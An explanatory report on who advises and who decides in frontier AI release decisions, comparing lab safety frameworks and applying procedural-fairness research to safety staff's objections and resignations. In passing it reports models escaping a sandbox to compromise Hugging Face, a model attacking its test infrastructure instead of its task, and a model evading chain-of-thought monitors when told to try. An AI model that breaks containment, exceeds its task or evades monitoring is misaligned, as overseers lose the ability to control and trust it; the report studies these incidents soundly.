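# Safety staff in frontier AI release decisions, and why safety researchers leave

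## What a release decision involves and where safety staff come in

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies employ safety staff to test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, build safeguards, or research how to keep AI under human control. The labs also publish safety frameworks, which are rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs before the company develops it further or releases it. Safety staff report their findings to executives, who usually make the release decision. This decision covers whether and when to make a model available, to whom, and with what safeguards, whether inside the company or outside it.

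The people who test a model and the people who release it sometimes disagree. Since 2020, a number of safety researchers have resigned from frontier AI companies, several with public statements about how their employers handle risk. Outsiders often take those statements as evidence that the companies make bad decisions. To judge whether they do, readers need to know what a release decision involves and who takes part in it.

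### From training to general release

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company trains and tests the model in sealed computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. A model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, so the public launch is the last of several decisions, and a safety researcher may well object to an earlier one.

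GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient model to follow because the company published dated posts about it along the way. In these posts, which are its own account, OpenAI reports test results and delays but names no tester and mentions no disagreement among staff.

Much of the later training of such a model is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the good attempts. A capable model can do damage even at this stage, before any customer has access to it. In July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, other OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, a sealed test environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave that incident and early test results on Astra as its reasons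 for urgently strengthening safeguards throughout training. It paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and held back its largest run until 28 August.

Safety staff at this stage mostly build and watch the defences. Automated monitors scan the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons, and trigger a security response when they detect something risky. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, though the company calls that standard an aspiration. Staff who write such a document would in effect be seeking permission to continue training, perhaps months before there is a product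 to launch.

Capability tests happen alongside this work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a qualitatively new one. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Automated tests give initial results, which slower "deep dives" with human experts can check. Staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They then compile a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders who advise management. Which employees do this work can change quickly. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026),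 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this.

Astra's results in early August were so strong that OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. That score was not conclusive because the model could have seen the answers in its training data, so staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had yet disclosed. In expert-led assessments, it also built working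 attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so.

Much of what safety staff contribute is the judgement they exercise during testing, well before anyone asks them whether to launch. Someone had to suspect the perfect score and think a new test worth building, and OpenAI's own rules describe the finding on whether a model has reached a threshold as a holistic judgement on all the evidence.

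Safeguard tests check whether the protections around the model hold. For Astra, OpenAI considered the risk that a malicious user could get help with an attack and the risk that the model could take harmful action nobody had authorised. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff also reworked the hardest tasks from the July evaluation to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

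These are good results on the company's own tests, but no test shows whether 91.5% is enough, so someone still has to decide. OpenAI also reported in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had become harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers instructed it to try. OpenAI released the model while it was still investigating that finding. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides and accepts any remaining risk.

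Employees usually get a model before customers do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, explains why this step needs its own governance. A company may give its own model privileged work, especially automating AI research. A model that schemes, meaning that it hides its aims from its overseers, could then help build its successors or do the work of safety researchers. OpenAI required Astra and similar models to pass what it calls a blocking alignment evaluation before internal use. This evaluation tests whether a model does what its developers intend, and a model that fails goes no further. Of all the steps in the release process, this is the closest to a sign-off by safety staff, although much depends on who sets the pass mark and who may waive it.

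OpenAI then released Astra in stages. It made the model broadly available from 3 September with its advanced cyber abilities restricted. It planned to give those abilities first to a small group of testers and later to more security defenders, through a programme named Daybreak Blue. Staff continue monitoring after launch, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for risk assessment at any point in a model's life, including after deployment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI shelved the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's safety tests. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the newsletter writer Zvi lists among new models in *AI #195*.

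### Being heard and changing the decision

Suppose that four days before a launch, a tester named Dana finds that a user can get the model to write working malware by spreading the request over several conversations. The executive in charge reads her report, meets with her to ask how often the trick works, and launches on schedule with a fix to follow. Dana has voice, the chance to present evidence and views to the people who decide, before or after the decision, but she has no influence, which is how much what staff say changes the decision. Tomas, a tester at another lab, has both voice and influence, because his report of the same flaw delays the launch by three weeks while engineers extend the filter to work across conversations.

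Overruling Dana is not wrong in itself. She knows the flaw better than anyone, but the executive may know that few users could exploit it, or that the model now on sale has a weaker safeguard, which makes waiting riskier than releasing. If every objection stopped a launch, the testers would be making the release decisions, and those decisions would need checking too.

Influence is also hard to see from outside. Dana's launch looks the same as one nobody objected to. Delays are nearly as ambiguous. Based on OpenAI's posts, Astra's could have been partly due to a tester who insisted, a threshold written down a year earlier, or the embarrassment of July. Anyone who judges a lab by its delays alone may therefore credit safety staff with influence they didn't have, and miss influence they had earlier, when they chose the tests.

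### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how objecting relates to leaving. Members of an organisation who think it is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty, their attachment to the organisation, makes them slower to leave and more likely to speak up first. Their choice depends largely on whether they think an objection might work, so those who come to think it useless are more likely to leave.

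This report studies objections and departures together because a low number of either can have more than one explanation. A lab may have no resignations because staff get a proper hearing, or because loyalty or unvested shares keep them there. It may have few recorded objections because there is little to object to, or because the people who would have objected have already left. Hirschman worried particularly about this last case because the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave.

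Staff objections can also carry more weight when a company fears that staff will leave. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that staff objections and public resignations have achieved a good deal for the effort involved, partly because labs fear that they will struggle to hire and keep talented people. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, similarly argued to Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the company's August pause. Neither offers a measurement, since Wiblin is campaigning for more such pressure and Freedman was judging from outside. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a warning may count for more when it comes from an engineer the company cannot easily replace.

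Safety researchers who hold much the same view can differ on whether to resign. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly replied that Coxon was correct, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger stayed, so a count of resignations would miss him. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, saw open support from current staff as what set this resignation apart from earlier ones.

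### How the company decided, or what it decided

A safety researcher who resigns may have a process complaint, an outcome disagreement or a strategy disagreement. A process complaint is an objection to how the company reached a decision, for example that an executive fixed the launch date before reading the researcher's report, or kept the report from the board. An outcome disagreement is an objection to the decision itself. The researcher may accept that the executive read everything and weighed it honestly, but still say that launching was wrong. A strategy disagreement is an objection to the whole course of a company or an industry, for example that no company should be racing to build frontier models. No single release decision would settle it.

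In a real case, someone may have an objection in one category but not another. OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls to match. In August 2026, just as Astra approached that level, OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Someone could think the September release was safe and still object to changing a rule as a model reaches it. Someone could also think the release was a mistake but accept the revision, since OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

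The kind of disagreement matters because the remedies differ. A lab can address a complaint about process by changing its procedure, such as by setting a deadline for executives to receive the test reports or requiring written answers to objections. A disagreement about the outcome may remain after such changes, although experiments on fairness give some reason to think that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily when they consider the procedure fair. Procedural changes are less likely to help with a disagreement about strategy, since someone who thinks the industry should stop is unlikely to stay because a lab has improved its release process.

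Departing staff rarely separate their reasons this clearly. Constantin quotes David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, as writing when he left that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it sprinted from launch to launch. He could mean that reviews are too hurried, that the company has released things it should have held back, or that the overall pace is wrong. A better review procedure would address the first concern but might not address the last.

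### Dates

- 2020–21: Researchers leave OpenAI, citing governance concerns according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, and found Anthropic.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework.
- 2024: Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders leave OpenAI, as NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* recounts.
- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig leaves OpenAI in the same week, per Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.
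- August 2026: OpenAI announces that it is pacing model development after the Hugging Face incident and early results on Astra.
- 8 September 2026: Coxon announces his resignation, as Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports.
- 3 October 2026: News breaks of Robinson's resignation, in the week in which, by Constantin's account, OpenAI shelves a new Astra launch.
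- November 2026: OpenAI names four outside groups as "embedded assessors", per Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

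## Who advises and who decides at each lab

Most of a lab's safety framework is about dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. The passage that assigns decisions to people is usually short and easy to miss. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework it takes up one page of 21, in an appendix. Anyone who wants to know how much power safety staff have on paper should find that passage first and put five questions to it:

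1. Who prepares the evidence?
2. Who reviews it?
3. Who decides?
4. Who can reverse the decision?
5. What may ordinary employees see?

Readers can usually answer these questions from the verbs in a lab's policy. A group that "recommends" is advising, however senior its members are. A board that "may review" a decision is allowed to review it but doesn't have to. The last question matters to someone like Dana, the tester whose report did not delay the launch. Unless she can see what the reviewers recommended, she cannot tell whether they dismissed her evidence or the executive overruled them.

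A lab's framework sets out what the lab has promised about who advises and who decides. It can establish that an executive was entitled to overrule the reviewers, but finding out whether one did takes records or testimony from the people involved.

### Which OpenAI rules are in force

OpenAI's main rules are in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. The first version set up a dedicated Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework because it no longer fits the systems the company is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

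OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by December 2026. When it rated Astra as Critical under the Preparedness Framework on 1 September, it linked to its announcement of the 2025 version. On 28 September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The 2025 version is therefore the best available guide to who decides, although OpenAI is replacing it and may already have stopped following some of its rules.

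A second document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. When publishing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer framework refers readers to the older one's appendix for details of how OpenAI governs deployment.

### From test results to a recommendation

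Version 2 covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents that only employees will use, if these substantially advance the frontier, and major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The SAG decides doubtful cases before testing begins. It also approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI gives the SAG the final word on few other matters, and these two come early, when a decision to test something burdens the company least.

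Staff then run the automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has already set an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous level. The Capabilities Report contains the results and any observation that should affect how the SAG interprets them, so testers can use it to report doubts about a score. The SAG can then decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a deep dive. If the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the SAG may end its review there, so the people who set the thresholds can influence a release without attending any meetings about it.

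A Safeguards Report covers the protections. It has to set out:

- the ways in which severe harm could come about, each matched to the safeguards against it;
- how well those safeguards work;
- the risk that remains, known as residual risk;
- any notable limitations of the information.

Dana's finding would belong in this report if the model was capable enough that the flaw could contribute to severe harm. The Preparedness Framework doesn't cover flaws that could cause only smaller harms, and OpenAI handles those risks elsewhere.

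The SAG compares the two reports with the threat model and considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Staff who test only OpenAI's models may have little evidence about whether the change would increase overall risk.

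Under Version 2, the SAG should also strive for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks". This may make its advice easier to accept, but the advisers then consider the drawbacks of delay before passing their recommendation to an executive, who will consider them again. An outsider who sees a mild recommendation cannot tell whether the SAG found little risk or moderated its advice.

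The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the SAG's members from several parts of the company for renewable one-year terms. Version 2 reserves no seats for safety staff. The same person appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs, so the chair's view can become the SAG's recommendation when members disagree. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, but version 2 does not require a record of minority views.

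Because terms are short, a member who has opposed several launches needs the goodwill of the person who wanted them in order to stay. Many corporate committees work this way, and it does not show that members hold back, but it makes the SAG's independence depend more on its members than on the rules. The SAG may ask outside experts for an opinion on the evidence, but it does not have to.

### The chief executive and the board

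The chief executive or a delegate, whom the framework calls "OpenAI Leadership", makes the final decision on the SAG's recommendation and is also responsible for resourcing the safety work, including any extra work on safeguards.

Leadership can also decide without the SAG taking part. OpenAI says the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning it cannot block a decision by delaying. There is a reasonable case for this clause. If leadership had to wait for a recommendation, the SAG could stop a launch by withholding one, and would in effect have a veto that nobody had openly given it.

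But the clause does more than prevent obstruction. Version 2 sets no minimum period for the SAG to study the reports, and it does not restrict decisions without the SAG to emergencies. Emergencies have a separate fast track, in which the SAG handles a report urgently and its chair coordinates with leadership. The text therefore allows an executive to launch a model while the SAG is still reading the reports. A lab could prevent obstruction without allowing this by giving reviewers a deadline, after which leadership may go ahead.

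OpenAI commits to publishing its reasons for major deployments, along with the scope and results of its testing. It does not list the SAG's recommendation among the things it will publish, so readers might never find out if leadership rejected the advice.

The Frontier Governance Framework sets stricter record-keeping requirements. OpenAI must document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on the SAG's recommendations, and must include foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Staff can cite this record later, for example if a tester finds that a safeguard is weaker than the justification assumed. The framework also covers smaller disasters, including a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, which is far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm.

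The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the chief executive. It can see the process, review decisions and require reports from leadership. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course, which is the strongest check on leadership in version 2. But the text does not require automatic referral to the board, even when leadership has rejected the SAG's advice or decided without it. The directors have to learn of the disagreement and choose to act, perhaps within days. For the European Union, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversees risk under the Frontier Governance Framework.

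Leadership also has the final say on changes to the rules. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides through the usual process. The person the framework is supposed to constrain can therefore approve a new version, subject to the board. The Frontier Governance Framework has a longer procedure, in which the SAG, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the general counsel and several other executives may propose changes. Material changes go to both boards for oversight, and the company must publish them with its justification within 30 days.

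### Reviews before launch

Version 2 mostly concerns deployment, when a company has already spent heavily on a model and may have promised it to customers. The stage reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November 2026 begin earlier, before employees use the model. They assess whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and the access it will have. During training, when the company knows less about how the model will behave, the assessment depends more on containment and monitoring. Once people are using the model, its alignment and the product's built-in controls matter more.

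OpenAI wrote that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board's committee. Under version 2, the SAG reviews the relevant reports for each deployment in scope. The November wording is looser and would allow some stage reviews to be settled below the SAG. That may be sensible, since a busy company could have many such reviews, few of them difficult. But a tester who objects at an early stage would still want to know who can escalate the case.

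Outsiders have also begun to supply evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The arrangements cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors who can talk to staff could hear a concern that never reached a Capabilities Report. Under version 2, though, outside findings are still part of the evidence, and leadership still makes the decision.

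### What OpenAI employees may see

Any OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards, with limits for highly sensitive information. If Dana worked there and the model launched even though the summary showed that the SAG had found the safeguards insufficient, she would know that her evidence had persuaded the reviewers but leadership had decided otherwise. If the SAG had found the safeguards sufficient, her disagreement would be with the reviewers, and she could ask whether they had read about the flaw.

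But she would have to know to ask, and version 2 sets no deadline for the reply. A summary that arrives a week after launch could help her understand the decision, but it would be too late for her to correct a mistake in the evidence. She is entitled only to the advice and the results behind it, so she may not learn why leadership rejected the advice. Employees can separately report suspected breaches of the framework through a channel for raising concerns.

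### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI reportedly disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face incident. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, cites a Financial Times report that senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

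An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report and said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin's article first appeared without a comment from OpenAI. In an update the next day, the outlet added the denial and acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment.

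The two accounts largely agree on who does the work but differ on whether three leads under one head of safety still amount to a Preparedness team. Whether anyone still assembles the evidence across subjects matters more for judging the procedure. Constantin thought no single team now had the whole picture. By OpenAI's account, Jain would be the natural person to have it, and the SAG would still receive reports on each model.

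Version 2 does not settle the matter, because it assigns no task to a Preparedness team by name. It refers to the SAG and to the leader of the safety organisation, so OpenAI could reorganise the people who prepare the evidence without changing or breaking a rule. Many frameworks define a role for the reviewers but not for the testers on whom the reviewers depend, a gap worth checking for.

### Anthropic's two signatures

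OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports have counterparts at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Since a major revision in February, the policy has been built around a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for the company's safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

An earlier version of the policy, 2.2 from May 2025, describes most clearly who decides. Staff prepared a Capability Report on whether a model had reached a threshold and, where necessary, a Safeguards Report on the protections. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to see that the company follows the policy, received these reports and decided whether to go ahead. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision, the relevant report and any feedback with the board and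 the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Versions 3.0 to 3.4 have their own section on governance, so these roles need to be checked against it for a current release.

Requiring a second signature from an official responsible for safety seems a stronger protection than anything at OpenAI, but its strength depends on who signs. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. He had the technical knowledge and standing to disagree with the chief executive, but he was also a senior executive with a large stake in the company's success. A tester with an objection still had to persuade the people at the top of the company.

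The Trust is more independent, since its members have no financial stake in Anthropic and it can appoint a majority of the board. Version 3.2, which Anthropic adopted in April 2026, lets the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and requires Anthropic to brief it regularly. The Trust must also approve the company's choice of reviewers, so executives can't pick a sympathetic reviewer on their own. Version 3.2 does not give the Trust a vote on each release, and the Trust's power over the board works too slowly to stop a launch planned for next week.

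Version 2.2 gave ordinary employees more access than OpenAI's framework did, and they did not have to ask for it. Anthropic committed to sharing summaries of the reports with its regular staff, leaving out highly sensitive information. It also committed to showing a fuller version to a smaller group who might spot technical problems, and to inviting their objections, so that they could contribute to the review as well as learn its result.

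### The changed pause commitment

The February 2026 policy revision changed what a safety objection at Anthropic can achieve. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

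Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the world could become less safe because the least careful companies would set the pace. This argument has some force, since a lab that stops loses customers, researchers and influence over standards, and another developer may create the same danger anyway. But the argument depends on predictions about competitors, and each lab can make it about the others.

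The change affects what safety staff have to prove. Under the original pledge, a tester who showed that the protections were inadequate could point to a rule that required a pause. Now she also has to be right about Anthropic's lead, which executives know more about than she does, so the same evidence could count for less. But the original pledge may have been less useful to her than it looked, since the company was willing to give it up when competition became strong enough.

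### Staff opinion as evidence

Anthropic sometimes uses employees' opinions as evidence about a model. One threshold in version 2.2 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to show whether a new model fell short of this threshold, so it asked staff who worked with the model. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reported a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

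People who use a model every day notice weaknesses that a test can miss, such as poor judgement about which experiment to run next. But only 16 people answered. If they were a random sample of a large technical staff, and none of them said yes, up to about 17% of their colleagues could still believe that the threshold was within reach (at 95% confidence). The respondents also work for a company that would face heavier obligations if they said yes. Even without pressure, they might disagree about what it means to replace a junior colleague.

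A survey of this kind gives staff a limited say, because someone else chooses the question, the respondents and how to count the answers. A lab that relies on surveys could publish the exact wording, how it chose respondents, and the reasons given by anyone who disagreed with the majority. Those reasons may be more informative than the percentage, particularly if the people who disagreed have used the model for the hardest work.

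In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work or undermine its oversight, and judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for faults in the company's safety arguments, wrote a separate review. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote another. Both reviewers broadly accepted the conclusion but criticised parts of the argument for it.

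Publishing the reviews let outsiders see where the reviewers disagreed with the report and how much the disagreement mattered. Few other practices at frontier labs make internal objections public. Still, the stress-testing team worked for the company it was reviewing, and the pilot report covered a model already in use, so no launch depended on it. A harder test of this process would be an unfavourable review completed before a release that executives wanted.

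### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The information on who advises and who decides at these companies comes from frameworks they published in 2025, and later versions may differ. The 2025 frameworks still show how differently labs describe a decision.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. Under the February 2025 version, staff test whether a model is approaching such a level. If it reaches one, they prepare a safety case for the protections, and general release follows only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds that case adequate. The framework mentions several internal councils that may approve the company's response, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence. A council that could reject a safety case would have more authority than OpenAI's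 SAG. But the quoted phrase does not identify which body reviews a given release, or whether safety staff have a majority or any votes on it. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, research and product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more information or requires further protections. This is similar to OpenAI's arrangement, but Meta has no named group comparable to the SAG. The teams that help review a product include those building it, who know the system best but are also the most committed to launching it.

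xAI's August 2025 Risk Management Framework relied more on numbers. One of its criteria for deployment was that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. The company also planned to appoint "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks. A fixed threshold leaves executives less room to reinterpret the evidence, which can help a tester whose results show that a model fails it. But it doesn't help with dangers the test doesn't measure, so a model could pass easily and still have the flaw that Dana found.

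### The five answers compared

The years show which version of each framework an answer comes from. A dash means the answer is not yet established, though the company may have a rule.

| Lab | Who prepares the evidence? | Who reviews it? | Who decides? | Who can reverse it? | What may employees see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025, with additions from 2026) | Staff, in Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | The SAG, whose members leadership appoints | The chief executive or a delegate, with or without the SAG | The board; no automatic referral | On request, a summary of results and the SAG's recommendation; no deadline |
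| Anthropic (2025, with additions from 2026) | Staff, in Capability and Safeguards Reports; since 2026, Risk Reports as well | Internal and outside experts; since April 2026, the Trust can request external review of Risk Reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust receive the decision before the company proceeds; the Trust can appoint a majority of directors | Summaries for regular staff; fuller reports for a smaller group |
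| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff, in capability tests and a safety case | A corporate governance body | The same body, by finding the safety case adequate or not | – | – |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams | The same teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | – | – |
| xAI (2025) | – | – | – | – | – |

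## What makes a procedure fair, and when fairness wins acceptance

A lab can state clearly who decides and still leave a tester like Dana feeling that nobody gave her a fair hearing. Psychologists have studied this reaction since the 1970s, mostly in courts, workplaces and university laboratories. Their subject is procedural fairness, which is the fairness of how people reach a decision rather than the fairness or wisdom of the decision itself. A fair procedure often makes an unwelcome decision easier to accept. It seems to help much less with people who see the decision as a matter of right and wrong, as some safety researchers may see the release of a dangerous model.

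None of this research was done at a frontier AI lab, but it still gives anyone designing a release procedure a list of things to get right and some reasons to expect limited benefits from doing so.

### Control over the process and control over the decision

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker, who studied how people settle legal disputes, distinguished process control from decision control in *Procedural Justice* (1975). *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) defines process control as the chance to present evidence before the decision, and decision control as a say in the decision itself. A defendant in a jury trial has a lot of process control, because his lawyer chooses the witnesses and arguments, but no decision control, because the jury gives the verdict.

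People in a legal dispute judge the courtroom procedure as well as the verdict. Colquitt (2012) reports in *Organizational Justice* that Thibaut and Walker argued that disputants saw a procedure as fair when they could voice their concerns in an effort to influence the outcome. On this view, disputants can see a court's procedure as fair even though the court cannot let them decide the verdict. The same may be true of staff at a lab whose executives want to keep the final decision.

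In these terms, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a good deal of process control over a release but almost no decision control, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shared decision control with the chief executive under the company's 2025 policy. Someone without decision control can still influence a release, as Tomas did when he delayed a launch without having a vote on it. An official who has a vote but always agrees with the chief executive may never change a decision.

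Process control can be weaker than it looks, because a tester can formally have her say while other people decide most of its content. If she writes twelve pages and a manager reduces them to one line for the executives, the manager controls what the executives hear. A colleague who chooses the tests or sets the deadline for results also takes some control away from her.

### Leventhal's six rules

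The psychologist Gerald Leventhal was interested in pay rather than trials. Equity theory, then influential, held that people judge a reward by comparing their own contributions and rewards with other people's. In *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory*, Leventhal (1980) argued that the theory neglected how managers decide what to pay, and he proposed six rules by which people judge whether a procedure is fair.

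| Rule | What it asks of a procedure | Example from a model release |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same treatment for different people and at different times | The lab holds its flagship model to the pass mark it set for a minor one. |
| Bias suppression | No self-interest or prejudice among those who decide | An executive whose bonus depends on the launch date leaves the review to someone else. |
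| Accuracy | Good information | Staff test the version that customers will get, not one from a month earlier. |
| Correctability | A way to reverse mistakes | A tester finds an error in the safeguards report, and the reviewers reopen their approval. |
| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns of everyone affected | Reviewers hear from security staff and outside biologists as well as the product team. |
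| Ethicality | Respect for basic moral standards | Managers do not mislead outside assessors or search private messages to find out who objected. |

Researchers still use these rules. In *Fairness in Leader–Follower Relationships*, Matta and Frank (2024) list consistency, bias suppression, accuracy and correctability, along with voice, among the criteria for a fair procedure.

The rules can conflict. The new test that OpenAI's staff built after Astra's perfect ExploitBench score made the evidence more accurate but less consistent, because earlier models had not been tested with it. Bias suppression can also conflict with representativeness. Excluding the product team from a review would remove a group with an obvious interest in launching, but the review would also lose the team's knowledge of how customers will use the model. Leventhal expected people to weight the rules differently in different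 situations, so a lab that satisfies five of the six is not necessarily fairer than one that satisfies four.

One person deciding alone can also satisfy all six rules. The rules constrain how the chief executive decides, but they do not require that anyone else have a vote.

People may take particular offence when a procedure breaks two fairness rules at once, by being both inconsistent and biased. In an experiment in *How do people react to negative procedures*, some participants could not give an opinion although another participant could. They reacted worst when the experimenter and the favoured participant both belonged to a different group from their own, which gave them grounds to suspect bias. In a second experiment, reactions were strongest when the experimenter had openly expressed a bias in the other participant's favour. A lab that invites the product leads to the launch meeting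 but leaves out the testers may therefore cause more resentment than one where the chief executive consults nobody.

### Engagement, explanation and clear expectations

Later researchers added the way in which decision-makers treat the people affected. Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe two parts of this, which are whether the decision-makers explain their reasons adequately and whether they treat people with dignity and respect. W. Chan Kim and Renée Mauborgne, who study business strategy, turned similar ideas into advice for managers in *Fair Process* (1997). They recommended three practices:

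- Engagement: managers ask the people affected for their views and let them challenge one another's ideas.
- Explanation: everyone involved learns why the managers decided as they did.
- Clear expectations: after the decision, people know the new rules, including what the company will hold them responsible for.

Kim and Mauborgne did not mean that staff should vote or that everyone must agree. Managers still make the decision.

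The executive who overruled Dana did fairly well on engagement, but she could have explained her decision better, for example by telling Dana that the model already on sale had the same flaw and a weaker filter. Dana could then have checked that claim and corrected it if it was wrong. To set clear expectations, the executive could have said who would write the fix, by when, and how much misuse would lead the company to withdraw the model.

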